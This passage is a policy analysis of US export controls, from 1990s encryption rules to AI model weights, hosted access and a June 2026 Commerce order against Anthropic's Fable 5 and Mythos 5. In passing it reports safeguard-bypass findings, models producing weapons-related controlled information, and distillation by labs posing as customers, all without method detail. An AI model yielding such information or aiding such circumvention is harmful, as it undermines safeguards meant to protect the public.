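Foreign companies were also selling encryption. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, started counting foreign products in 1993 and had found 656 by December 1997. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated the list at George Washington University in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999). They posted requests on mailing lists, checked trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web, and in three weeks they added 149 products. The new total was 805 products from 35 countries, including 139 from the United Kingdom and 104 from Germany. At least 167 of the products used encryption methods that allow keys longer than the 56 bits of DES.

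The count included every hardware or software product the researchers could identify, from chips and telephones to free programs. They did not record sales, so a product with a dozen customers counted as much as one with a million. Some of the apparent growth since 1997 may come from better searching. For example, Mexico's count rose from one product to six because the researchers found a company that had existed since 1996.

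Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the research, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which sold security software. The interpretation therefore deserves more caution than the list of products, though these connections are no reason to doubt that the products existed.

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that foreign and American products were comparable in quality on average. They relied on products that Network Associates' laboratory had bought or downloaded over the years, and they described no systematic tests. For *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council panel had earlier read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products on the list. It found several that handled keys badly, including a British one that accepted a key of a single character.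 But the panel had no reason to believe that American stand-alone products were any better. It cited a magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography who took less than two hours to open files protected by four of eight popular American programs. Comparable quality therefore partly meant that products from both countries were often poor.

Some American companies avoided the controls by working abroad. Hoffman and colleagues name Sun, RSA and PGP among those that bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad so they could ship products from countries with looser rules. Others financed foreign encryption firms. In 1996 RSA announced that it would help fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software, which the National Research Council thought might be stronger than anything RSA could easily export. An American company could also legally sell a program without encryption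 to a friendly foreign company, which then added the encryption and resold it.

Hoffman and colleagues do not say how many jobs or products moved abroad. Cryptographic expertise already existed in many countries, so they did not think the United States was losing a technology it had once had to itself. When the government invited proposals to replace DES, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad.

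The controls also gave foreign companies a selling point. The German company Brokat, founded in 1994, entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. It had half of the European market by 1998, according to a Commerce Department advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. Encryption accounted for no more than a tenth of its revenue, so its American competitors were also losing sales of banking software. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program that passed the traffic of an exported 40-bit browser through its own 128-bit encryption, so a bank could use an American browser and still get around the export limit.

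*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the count 17 years later, during a debate over whether the government should require access to encrypted messages. It found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them foreign. *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016) acknowledged that the list was incomplete and contained errors. The two surveys also covered different things. The 2016 count left out equipment for industrial sites, for instance, so its lower foreign total does not mean that the foreign industry had shrunk since 1999. American companies had been exporting strong encryption for 16 years by then, so the new count is evidence of how international the market had become rather than of what the controls had done.

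Schneier and colleagues overstate the evidence when they take the 1999 survey as proof that the controls "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption around the world. A list of products cannot show how many there would have been without the controls, and a product can be available without many people using it.

### Stopping knowledge and slowing everyday use

By the 1990s the mathematics of strong encryption was in textbooks, and no export rule could remove it. But the rules could still affect what ordinary software did by default. Most people never change their security settings, so if a popular browser encrypts weakly, most of its users' messages will be easy to read, even though anyone could download something better. A determined spy can evade the controls, but they still help an agency that collects foreign communications in bulk.

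*Encryption Technology* (Nunno 1998), a briefing for Congress, reports that supporters of the controls conceded that strong encryption products were already available but argued that few people used them. The supporters hoped that new products whose keys the government could obtain would replace the strong ones before those became common.

The National Research Council's panel largely accepted that the controls had caused a delay, and described their effect on the worldwide use of encryption as "nontrivial". American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and the controls limited their sales of products with encryption. Foreign companies had not filled the gap, because most sold encryption as a separate product instead of building it into word processors, browsers or email programs. A January 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose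 foreign software with encryption. Many of the foreign products in the university's 1999 list were specialized tools, so the list does not refute this argument.

The best evidence of delay comes from the United States, where strong encryption was legal all along. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser with 128-bit encryption, but limited the version on its website to export strength because foreigners could download it. Far more Americans used the downloaded version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with 40-bit encryption, and the panel expected many American customers to leave it that way, although they could replace it with something stronger. Selling two versions of a program meant marketing and supporting both, so companies tended to sell everyone the weaker one. Even the FBI told the panel that the controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products within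 the United States. If the controls slowed adoption among customers who were allowed to buy strong encryption, they very probably slowed it among foreigners too.

A critic could reply that few people anywhere wanted encryption at the time. Most Americans did not use it either, and the panel could not separate the effect of the controls from lack of interest, though it thought both had probably contributed. To measure the delay properly, researchers would need to know how much foreign traffic people would have encrypted without the controls, and none of these studies tried to estimate that.

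The length of the delay is therefore a matter of judgment. About five years is a reasonable guess for mass-market products, because ordinary software had little need for encryption before the web became popular in the mid-1990s, and American companies could sell software with strong encryption almost everywhere from 2000. The delay was probably close to zero for the most capable targets, because the major powers designed their own encryption. The panel expected large corporations and rich governments to do the same more often than small companies and poor countries, so the controls mostly affected people with less money or less need for secrecy.

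The National Research Council panel thought the controls had worked to some extent, but it proposed letting companies export DES and gradually relaxing the remaining controls. It also recommended that the government promote the wide use of cryptography to protect businesses, individuals and the country as a whole.

### Estimates of lost sales

The table combines estimates that the National Research Council collected with a 1998 figure from Nunno. The Business Software Alliance and the Computer Systems Policy Project represented software and computer companies.

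| Source of the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association survey | $160 million in 1993 | Known losses from the controls |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | $6–9 billion | Revenue at risk because companies could not export DES or similar encryption |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $3–6 billion a year by 2000 | Possible lost sales of encryption products |
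| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $30–60 billion a year by 2000 | Possible lost sales of the associated computer systems |
| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | $35–96 billion over 1998–2002 | Losses throughout the American economy |

These estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Even one product's lost sales are hard to count. Customers bought Lotus Notes to share documents and messages with colleagues, but they would not have bought it without encryption. If a foreign company rejected Notes because the exported version's encryption was too weak, Lotus lost the price of the whole program. Estimates based only on sales of stand-alone encryption products leave out this loss, while those based on every program that might contain encryption include many sales that the controls never affected.

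The National Research Council estimated the market affected by the cryptography controls in two ways. Sales of stand-alone security products were several hundred million dollars a year, while all the hardware and software that might include encryption was worth many tens of billions. The panel could not determine the market's size to within a factor of 100, but it considered even the low figure nontrivial and expected it to grow.

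It was also difficult to find out why an American company had lost a particular sale. A foreign customer who chose a German supplier may have wanted stronger encryption or merely a lower price. Another may have expected trouble with licenses and never approached an American company, which then had no lost sale to report. The panel heard from one company that had lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES products to a foreign firm, but such cases cannot be added up to a national total.

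Industry had reasons both to overstate and to understate what the controls cost. Trade groups were campaigning against the controls, and national security officials considered their figures greatly exaggerated. But some companies told the panel in confidence that they avoided complaining in public because they feared worse treatment on future license applications. Sales figures also leave out products that companies never built. One large company was reluctant to write its software in separate modules, normally good engineering practice, because officials might object that a foreign customer could swap in a stronger encryption module.

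The two largest estimates depend on forecasts. In 1995, the Computer Systems Policy Project guessed how much business would be exposed in 2000. The Economic Strategy Institute added slower growth in industries that depend on encryption, and savings that companies would miss if they were afraid to use the internet. Its lead author called the study the first systematic calculation by an organization outside the high-tech industry (Gillogly, 1998, *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*), but such indirect losses are hard to predict even for an independent organization.

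A news item in McCullagh (1998), *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, contrasts the institute's upper estimate of $96 billion with a much lower figure from the Congressional Budget Office. The comparison is misleading because the budget office estimated only what consumers would pay if the government required key escrow, while the institute's $96 billion excluded key escrow. The budget office's estimate was $200 million to $2 billion a year. Including key escrow would have raised the institute's total to $140 billion. The extra $44 billion over five years is nearly $9 billion a year, still more than four times the budget office's highest figure.

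Lost sales also overstate the loss to the country. If a company sells less software abroad, its programmers and capital can usually move to other, less profitable work. In February 2000 the Congressional Research Service suggested that export controls of all kinds cost the economy between 5 and 35 percent of the export sales they prevented. By that ratio, $6 billion in lost encryption sales would mean an economic loss of $300 million to $2.1 billion. The ratio comes from studies of other trade policies, so it is only a rough guide. It also leaves out any lasting harm to innovation, which could be much larger but is much harder to estimate.

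### Weak encryption that outlasted the rules

Weak encryption exposed its users to criminals and foreign spies as well as to the NSA. It also became less secure quickly as computers improved. Nunno reports that in January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student linked 250 computers and broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The MIT student had needed eight days a year earlier.

The National Research Council described a break-in at a multinational company's customer support offices in China, where intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage. But a Chinese company owned the site, so the multinational could not easily use the licensing arrangements available to American subsidiaries.

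The controls even interfered with security tools the government did not want to restrict. Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, could also encrypt messages. To avoid trouble with the export rules, most sites that offered its source code removed all the encryption routines, including those needed for identity checks. The rules were looser for products that only checked identity, but many companies did not know this or did not trust it.

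The longest-lasting damage came from the "export-grade" modes of secure web connections. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers agree on an encryption method that both support, then often use public-key cryptography to create a shared secret key. The 1992 agreement that set the 40-bit limit also capped public keys in mass-market exports at 512 bits. A 512-bit public key is weaker than its length suggests, because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possibility. Software makers built in the weak modes to satisfy the rules, and many programs still supported them long after the rules had changed.

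In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker who could interfere with a connection force it back into these export-grade modes, even if the browser and the website both supported much stronger encryption. FREAK, published in March, affected connections that used RSA, a common type of public-key cryptography. Bassill, a security blogger, soon afterwards described Logjam as the equivalent flaw for Diffie-Hellman key exchange, another common type.

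*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.4 percent of secure sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable to Logjam. About four fifths of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could do most of the computation once and reuse it against all of them. The major browser makers responded by rejecting such short keys. The paper measured how many sites were exposed, not how many were attacked, so the harm is unknown.

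The same researchers estimated that a government able to break one widely used 1,024-bit prime could passively read connections to 18 percent of the top million secure sites. That number is more alarming, but it concerns ordinary encryption, so it should not be counted among the harms of export control. Even for the export-grade modes, the government shares the blame with software developers and website operators, who had 15 years to remove them.

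## What export law can reach: weights, access, outputs and open release

Encryption companies shipped programs that customers ran on their own computers, so a foreign sale was plainly an export. But an AI developer can serve foreign customers without sending them its model. Officials usually have to identify something that has left the country or reached a foreigner before they can require a license.

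### How an exporter decides whether it needs a license

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes controls on dual-use exports, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set the detailed rules. The EAR apply to "items", which are goods, software and technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item. They cover all items in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products with American content or origins, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

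An export normally happens when someone sends an item out of the country. The EAR also treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Whether an export needs a license depends first on the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled item an entry number. Cremean (2025) points out in *AI Export Controls* that an item not on the list is still subject to rules on who receives it and how they use it. For example, companies need a license to supply the foreign organizations on the Entity List.

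CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes another set of rules from the early 1990s, called catch-all controls. They forbid unlicensed exports of any item, however ordinary, if the exporter knows it will help someone make or use missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters count as knowing this if they are aware of a high probability that the item will be used that way, or if they deliberately avoid the facts.

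Some material falls outside the EAR altogether. The most important exclusion for AI is for software and technology that someone has published.

The EAR also bar American people and companies from supporting these weapons programs anywhere, even with foreign or freely available software, and CSET notes that "support" includes services. Because this rule does not depend on an export, it suits hosted access better than most of export law does. A developer that knowingly let a bioweapons laboratory use its model would probably break the rule. In December 2022 Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power to extend such restrictions to work for foreign military, security and intelligence services.

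### Controls without a list entry

BIS can use an is-informed letter, or even a spoken notice, to require a license for an unlisted item if it believes the transaction could contribute to a prohibited use. CSET gives the example of a foreign company that plans to pass an American AI model to a buyer who might use it to develop a missile. BIS could require a license for the transfer and then decline to grant one.

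Even with such a letter, BIS can restrict only an export or another activity that the regulations cover, and only if there is a risk of one of the uses they name. These limits became important when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter of this kind in June 2026.

ECRA also authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. To identify them, officials must weigh how far other countries have developed them, how a control would affect American development, and whether it would limit their spread abroad. Cremean thought in 2025 that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. The case for a control is stronger when a model has a dangerous capability that no foreign model matches, but it weakens as foreign developers catch up.

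Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish the technical features that concern the government. This would be more transparent than an is-informed letter, which binds only the company that receives it, because every developer would know which models needed a license.

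### One model in four transactions

Suppose a California company has trained a frontier model with its own money and keeps the weights on servers in Oregon. The table shows the company's likely position under export law in December 2026 if BIS has not sent it a letter and the company has no reason to suspect a military or weapons-related use.

| What the company does | Is it an export? | Does it need a license? |
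|---|---|---|
| Sends the weights to a business in France | Almost certainly | No, because no list entry covers model weights as such |
| Gives a French engineer in California the weights | Probably, as a deemed export | No, for the same reason |
| Lets a customer in France use the hosted model | Probably not | No, unless an answer itself contains controlled technology |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | Probably not, because the EAR exclude published material | No |

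By default, the company can do all four without a license. The government's power over the model depends on end-use rules, individual letters and controls it has yet to write.

### Sending the weights abroad

Until recently the control list had an entry for model weights, 4E091, which the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created for closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold. By Meta's figure, Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, was trained with a little over a third of that computing. It would have been exempt anyway as a published model.

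The rule barred exports of the covered weights to arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries could store the weights, and only in data centers that met strict security standards. A companion provision extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

A computing threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and design instead of more computing power. A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of capable models unless officials kept lowering it.

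The Commerce Department never enforced the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. The announcement did not repeal the rule, because an agency cannot repeal a regulation through a press release. In February 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the White House a second rule for review, apparently to complete the repeal, but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

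In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also concluded that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA.

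The formal repeal came on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that a new rule removed entry 4E091 and most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. Gayed's investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that the definition of "model weights" was also removed. The repeal is already in force, though BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

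For 18 months, the United States had a legally valid control on model weights that officials had promised to ignore. Harvard Law Review treated entry 4E091 as already rescinded when it discussed the Anthropic order in June 2026, but the entry was still in the regulations. The entry would not have settled the dispute over hosted access because it covered weights and not the use of a model.

A company that sends unencrypted weights to France is still exporting them, though it no longer needs a license under 4E091. It would need a license if the recipient were a missile program or if BIS had sent it a letter requiring one. Another entry on the control list might also apply if the weights amounted to technology for a controlled item.

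Under a 2016 amendment, sending technology to a foreign server is not an export if the technology stays encrypted from end to end to an approved standard and the sender does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country. The export takes place only when someone abroad receives the means to read the technology. This exemption suits a backup copy of the weights better than a working copy, because a server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

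### Giving the weights to a foreign engineer

The French engineer in California is a foreign person under the EAR unless he or she is a US citizen, a permanent resident or someone with protected status, such as a refugee. If the engineer is a foreign person, the company has to determine whether it has "released" anything.

BIS explained in its 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. An engineer who has a password to the weights but never uses it has probably received nothing. This test fits weights poorly, because even a long look at billions of numbers reveals very little, while the value of weights comes from being able to copy and run them.

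It is also unclear how export law classifies weights. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but excludes object code, the compiled program that a computer runs. According to Harvard Law Review, which quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein to that effect, giving a person access to weights is probably a release of technology. A developer could reply that weights are more like object code, since computers use them directly and people cannot read them. If a court agreed, handing the weights to the engineer in California would not be a deemed export, but emailing them to Paris would still be an ordinary export.

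The answer would matter a great deal if BIS imposed a new control. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the American AI workforce in important technical fields. They may work with models that are more capable than the public versions and lack some of their safeguards. The article recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense contractors already use. A laboratory with such a plan screens its staff, restricts access to sensitive files and records how people use its internal models, so it does not have to exclude foreign staff entirely.

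### Selling hosted access to a customer in France

When a customer in Lyon queries a model hosted in Oregon, the customer receives the answer but never sees the weights, which stay in Oregon. BIS has considered similar arrangements in three advisory opinions.

In 2009, BIS advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers create and send abroad. In 2011, it added that such a company does not need deemed-export licenses for foreign technical staff who can access its customers' controlled data. In the 2014 opinion, which is the closest to hosted AI, BIS found "no export of software" when customers used software online without downloading it.

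Latham & Watkins cautions that the opinions cover narrow questions and were never meant as complete rules for cloud computing. Still, BIS had all three on its website in June 2026, and Mayer Brown says that companies widely rely on them. BIS may change its interpretation, but it would have to explain why a hosted AI model differs from other software used online.

The government's best explanation is probably distillation. If a competitor can reproduce much of a model's ability by training on its answers, access to the model might amount to a slow release of the technology inside it. But Harvard Law Review compares the model to object code. Giving a foreigner a compiled program inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. The possibility of extracting a technology therefore does not normally count as releasing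 it.

This comparison fits a foreign user in California better than it fits the customer in Lyon. Sending object code abroad is an ordinary export, so the exclusion would not protect a company that shipped a compiled program to France. The better argument for the customer in Lyon is that no part of the model goes to France.

Distillation is also a poor reason to require a license for every user or to treat each reply as an export of the model. A laboratory that collects millions of answers may be copying the model, but someone who asks for help with a tax return is not. The risk of distillation could justify limits on bulk use or on particular customers.

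Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses when foreigners use a controlled item over a network, if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, after an earlier version had stalled in the Senate. It was still pending on June 30, according to Mayer Brown. Its sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips, but Latham & Watkins notes that its wording could cover many other items.

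Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS has no authority to require a license for remote use of chips. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS needs new authority to regulate remote access. The bill is reasonable evidence of what its sponsors believed, but it does not prove what ECRA means, because legislators sometimes propose a law to remove doubt about an existing one.

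In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on rented chips without waiting for Congress. The rule requires a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It applies to the sale of the chips, which are clearly items, so BIS does not have to classify their remote use as an export.

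The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. One provision comes close to licensing a service, because it requires data centers that already serve such customers to obtain a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". But BIS (2026) presented the rule as a measure on chips and servers, and the rule does not affect the customer in Lyon.

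### Treating each answer as controlled technology

A model hosted in Oregon can send answers to a user in France. Just Security argues that an answer can itself be subject to export control. The EAR and the ITAR, the State Department's rules for arms exports, define controlled information by what people can do with it. A working design for a missile guidance system is therefore just as sensitive whether a model or an engineer wrote it. This part of the argument is convincing, because neither definition depends on who or what produced the information.

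The evidence that current models produce such information is thinner. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with help from an expert who had previously classified items for the State Department. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one weapons category, even though the testers did not try to get around any safeguards. But the testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, and they kept the categories secret to avoid helping others misuse the models, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the results were.

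Just Security concludes that the exporter of a controlled answer is the company that developed and runs the model, because the customer in France only receives it. The 2009 advisory opinion says that a provider of computing power is not the exporter of its customers' work. That may not protect an AI developer, which supplies much of the software and knowledge that customers of an ordinary cloud service bring themselves. The company could also face civil penalties if a user tricked the model into answering, since civil liability for export violations does not require intent.

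The exclusion for published information would protect many answers, because models learn largely from public text. It would probably not protect an answer that combined scattered facts into a design nobody had published. In the 1979 case over the hydrogen bomb article, Judge Warren similarly found that assembling public facts could add something new. Sending an answer privately to one customer also does not count as publishing it.

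The argument about outputs is the most plausible way to apply the ordinary export rules to hosted access, but it does not easily justify restricting a whole model. Under the EAR, information counts as technology only if it is required to develop, produce or use an item, so an answer about French cooking does not qualify. Whether technology needs a license depends on the item and the destination. Harvard Law Review adds that answers a model has not yet generated do not exist, and that BIS has said potential access is not a release. Officials could more easily punish the release of a particular controlled answer than require a license for every conversation.

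Even this narrower approach would be hard to follow. An expert may need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, while a model replies in seconds. The same answer might need no license for a Canadian in Canada but be forbidden for a Russian in Russia, and users can lie about who and where they are. Just Security proposes that agencies focus on the most sensitive fields, accept that filters will sometimes fail, and consider whether foreign models already give similar answers. If they do, blocking only American models would achieve little.

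### Posting the weights for everyone

BIS has less power over public posting than over a sale to one foreign customer because its export rules exclude published material. It kept this exclusion even in the AI Diffusion Rule, its most ambitious attempt to control model weights.

If the company made each user promise not to share the weights, they would probably not count as published under the exclusion, which requires that people be free to pass the material on. The exclusion also seems unlikely to protect a widely used hosted model such as Fable 5, because the public can use the model but cannot obtain the software or pass it on. Harvard Law Review, however, suggests that the exclusion might apply to such a model.

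The outcome is less clear if BIS intervenes just before a release. Until the company posts the weights, they are unpublished and subject to the EAR. If BIS sent an is-informed letter the day before, it could argue that the company now needed a license. The company could reply that publishing the weights takes them outside the regulations and that the letter was an unlawful restraint on speech. The text of the exclusion favors the company, but a cautious company might still delay the release while its lawyers argued.

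Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one, since large models take a lot of computing power to train, run and modify. Chatham House finds some evidence that chip controls have limited the computing power available to Chinese companies. The controls did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from developing highly competitive open-weight models.

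Officials can also restrict the help Americans give. An American company may not help a foreign missile program use a model, even one that anyone can download. CSET argues that such rules avoid the problem of prior restraint because they regulate a person's activities rather than the information they release. This argument is persuasive for hands-on engineering work, but less so if the forbidden help consists of publishing instructions.

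In August 2026 Tech Policy Press published an article arguing for a ban on open-weight models that fail a mandatory safety review. It quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that people share published weights around the world "in minutes", so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. The article compares this objection to a familiar argument against gun control. The comparison is reasonable for casual domestic misuse, which even an imperfect ban might reduce. It is less convincing for export control, because the main targets are foreign governments and companies that American police cannot reach.

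### How AI capabilities get past the controls

A foreign competitor has three main ways to obtain an American model's abilities without permission. It can train its own model on the American model's answers, steal the weights, or use a similar open-weight model from another country.

A license requirement would not easily prevent distillation, because a foreign laboratory can pose as an ordinary customer, as Anthropic says three Chinese laboratories did. The developer has to detect fraudulent accounts itself, for example by checking for unusually large numbers of similar questions.

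According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the Trump administration seemed certain in July 2026 to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List to protect American investment in frontier models. A listing can cut a company off from American suppliers, but it cannot remove abilities the company's models have already learned, and it does not in itself prevent Americans from downloading models the company has published.

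Export licensing does little against theft because thieves don't apply for licenses. The security standards in the AI Diffusion Rule would have made some weights stored abroad harder to steal. The repeal removed those standards along with the license requirement, so it slightly weakened the law's protection against theft.

Foreign developers can also develop similar capabilities on their own and publish the results. The United States has little power to stop them, but their own governments may be able to. Uren reports that Beijing is considering restricting exports of Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could reduce the worldwide supply of powerful open models more than any American rule on American companies could.

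The value of an American restriction depends heavily on how far open models trail closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the gap was about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch expected the gap to shrink rapidly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at less than a year. That figure is more recent and a better guide to the present, although it predates Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

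The lag between open and closed models varies too much between tasks for a single figure to describe it well. Open models might match closed ones at writing essays long before they match them at finding software flaws, which governments care much more about. Still, on these estimates, restricting a leading American model would probably delay the general spread of its abilities by months. The encryption controls caused a delay of perhaps five years, at a time when foreign companies offered few equivalent mass-market products.

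## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and what followed

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two models that Anthropic offered only through hosted access. Anthropic switched both off within hours, and the department withdrew the restriction 18 days later, after the company made several commitments. No court decided whether the department had the power to impose the restriction, but other developers had seen what could happen to a company that refused a government request.

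### The executive order of June 2

The administration had promised a voluntary system ten days before it restricted Anthropic's models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and to design a review for the most capable models. The White House let the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

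A developer could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could select those partners together with officials. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order sets no waiting period between the partners' access and public release.

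The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. A restriction based on export law could therefore contradict the spirit of the order without violating its terms.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, about two months before officials finished designing the review. Several people told Fox Business that the government had made clear the launch would be the first test of the new order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

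The company had already let the government examine the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that its staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, with help from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly unlocks the abilities the safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company said only that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object. Because the review was voluntary, officials had no formal approval to give, and the two sides could easily have understood the same conversations differently.

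Anthropic and the government also had little trust in each other by then. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models. In the spring, officials approved a list of 111 organizations that would receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, the events of the following week gave officials an opportunity to take a step that the NSA already wanted.

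### The day of the order

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Jassy had first mentioned the problem on a call with the White House about something else. He also told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all frontier models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

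An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. An administration official said the government had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

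Some later accounts, including Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, describe the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the letter. In Axios' chronology, the deadline passed nearly three hours before the letter arrived, so the government first made an informal demand and turned to export law when the company did not comply.

### What the letter required

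Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an individual license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a license to send a model out of the United States, move it between foreign countries, transfer it within a foreign country, or release it to foreign persons inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could apply through the ordinary online licensing system of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil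 penalties" for violations.

Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain how those services would use the models or what evidence the government had, and he did not mention the safeguard bypass or cybersecurity.

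Anthropic described the letter as an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access, but the text was less clear. It restricted sending or releasing "the model", which customers with hosted access never receive. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former policy adviser at the Commerce Department, wrote on X that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", Gizmodo reported. (An API lets other companies' software use a model.) On that reading, Anthropic could have kept Fable running for customers and barred only some of its staff from the weights. But officials had spent the day demanding that Anthropic take the models offline, and few companies would risk criminal prosecution by relying on a drafting error.

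### Why the two legal provisions fit badly

Lutnick relied on one provision of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and one of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The provision suits a broad restriction because it covers technologies rather than particular buyers. But it sets out a procedure for deciding which technologies qualify, including consultation between agencies and public notice.

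The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), is one of the rules that let BIS send an is-informed letter. It applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or a "military-intelligence end user". BIS can act quickly under this rule, but the rule concerns the military intelligence services of a defined set of countries. Harvard Law Review lists Russia, China and Venezuela among them and calls the choice of provision odd.

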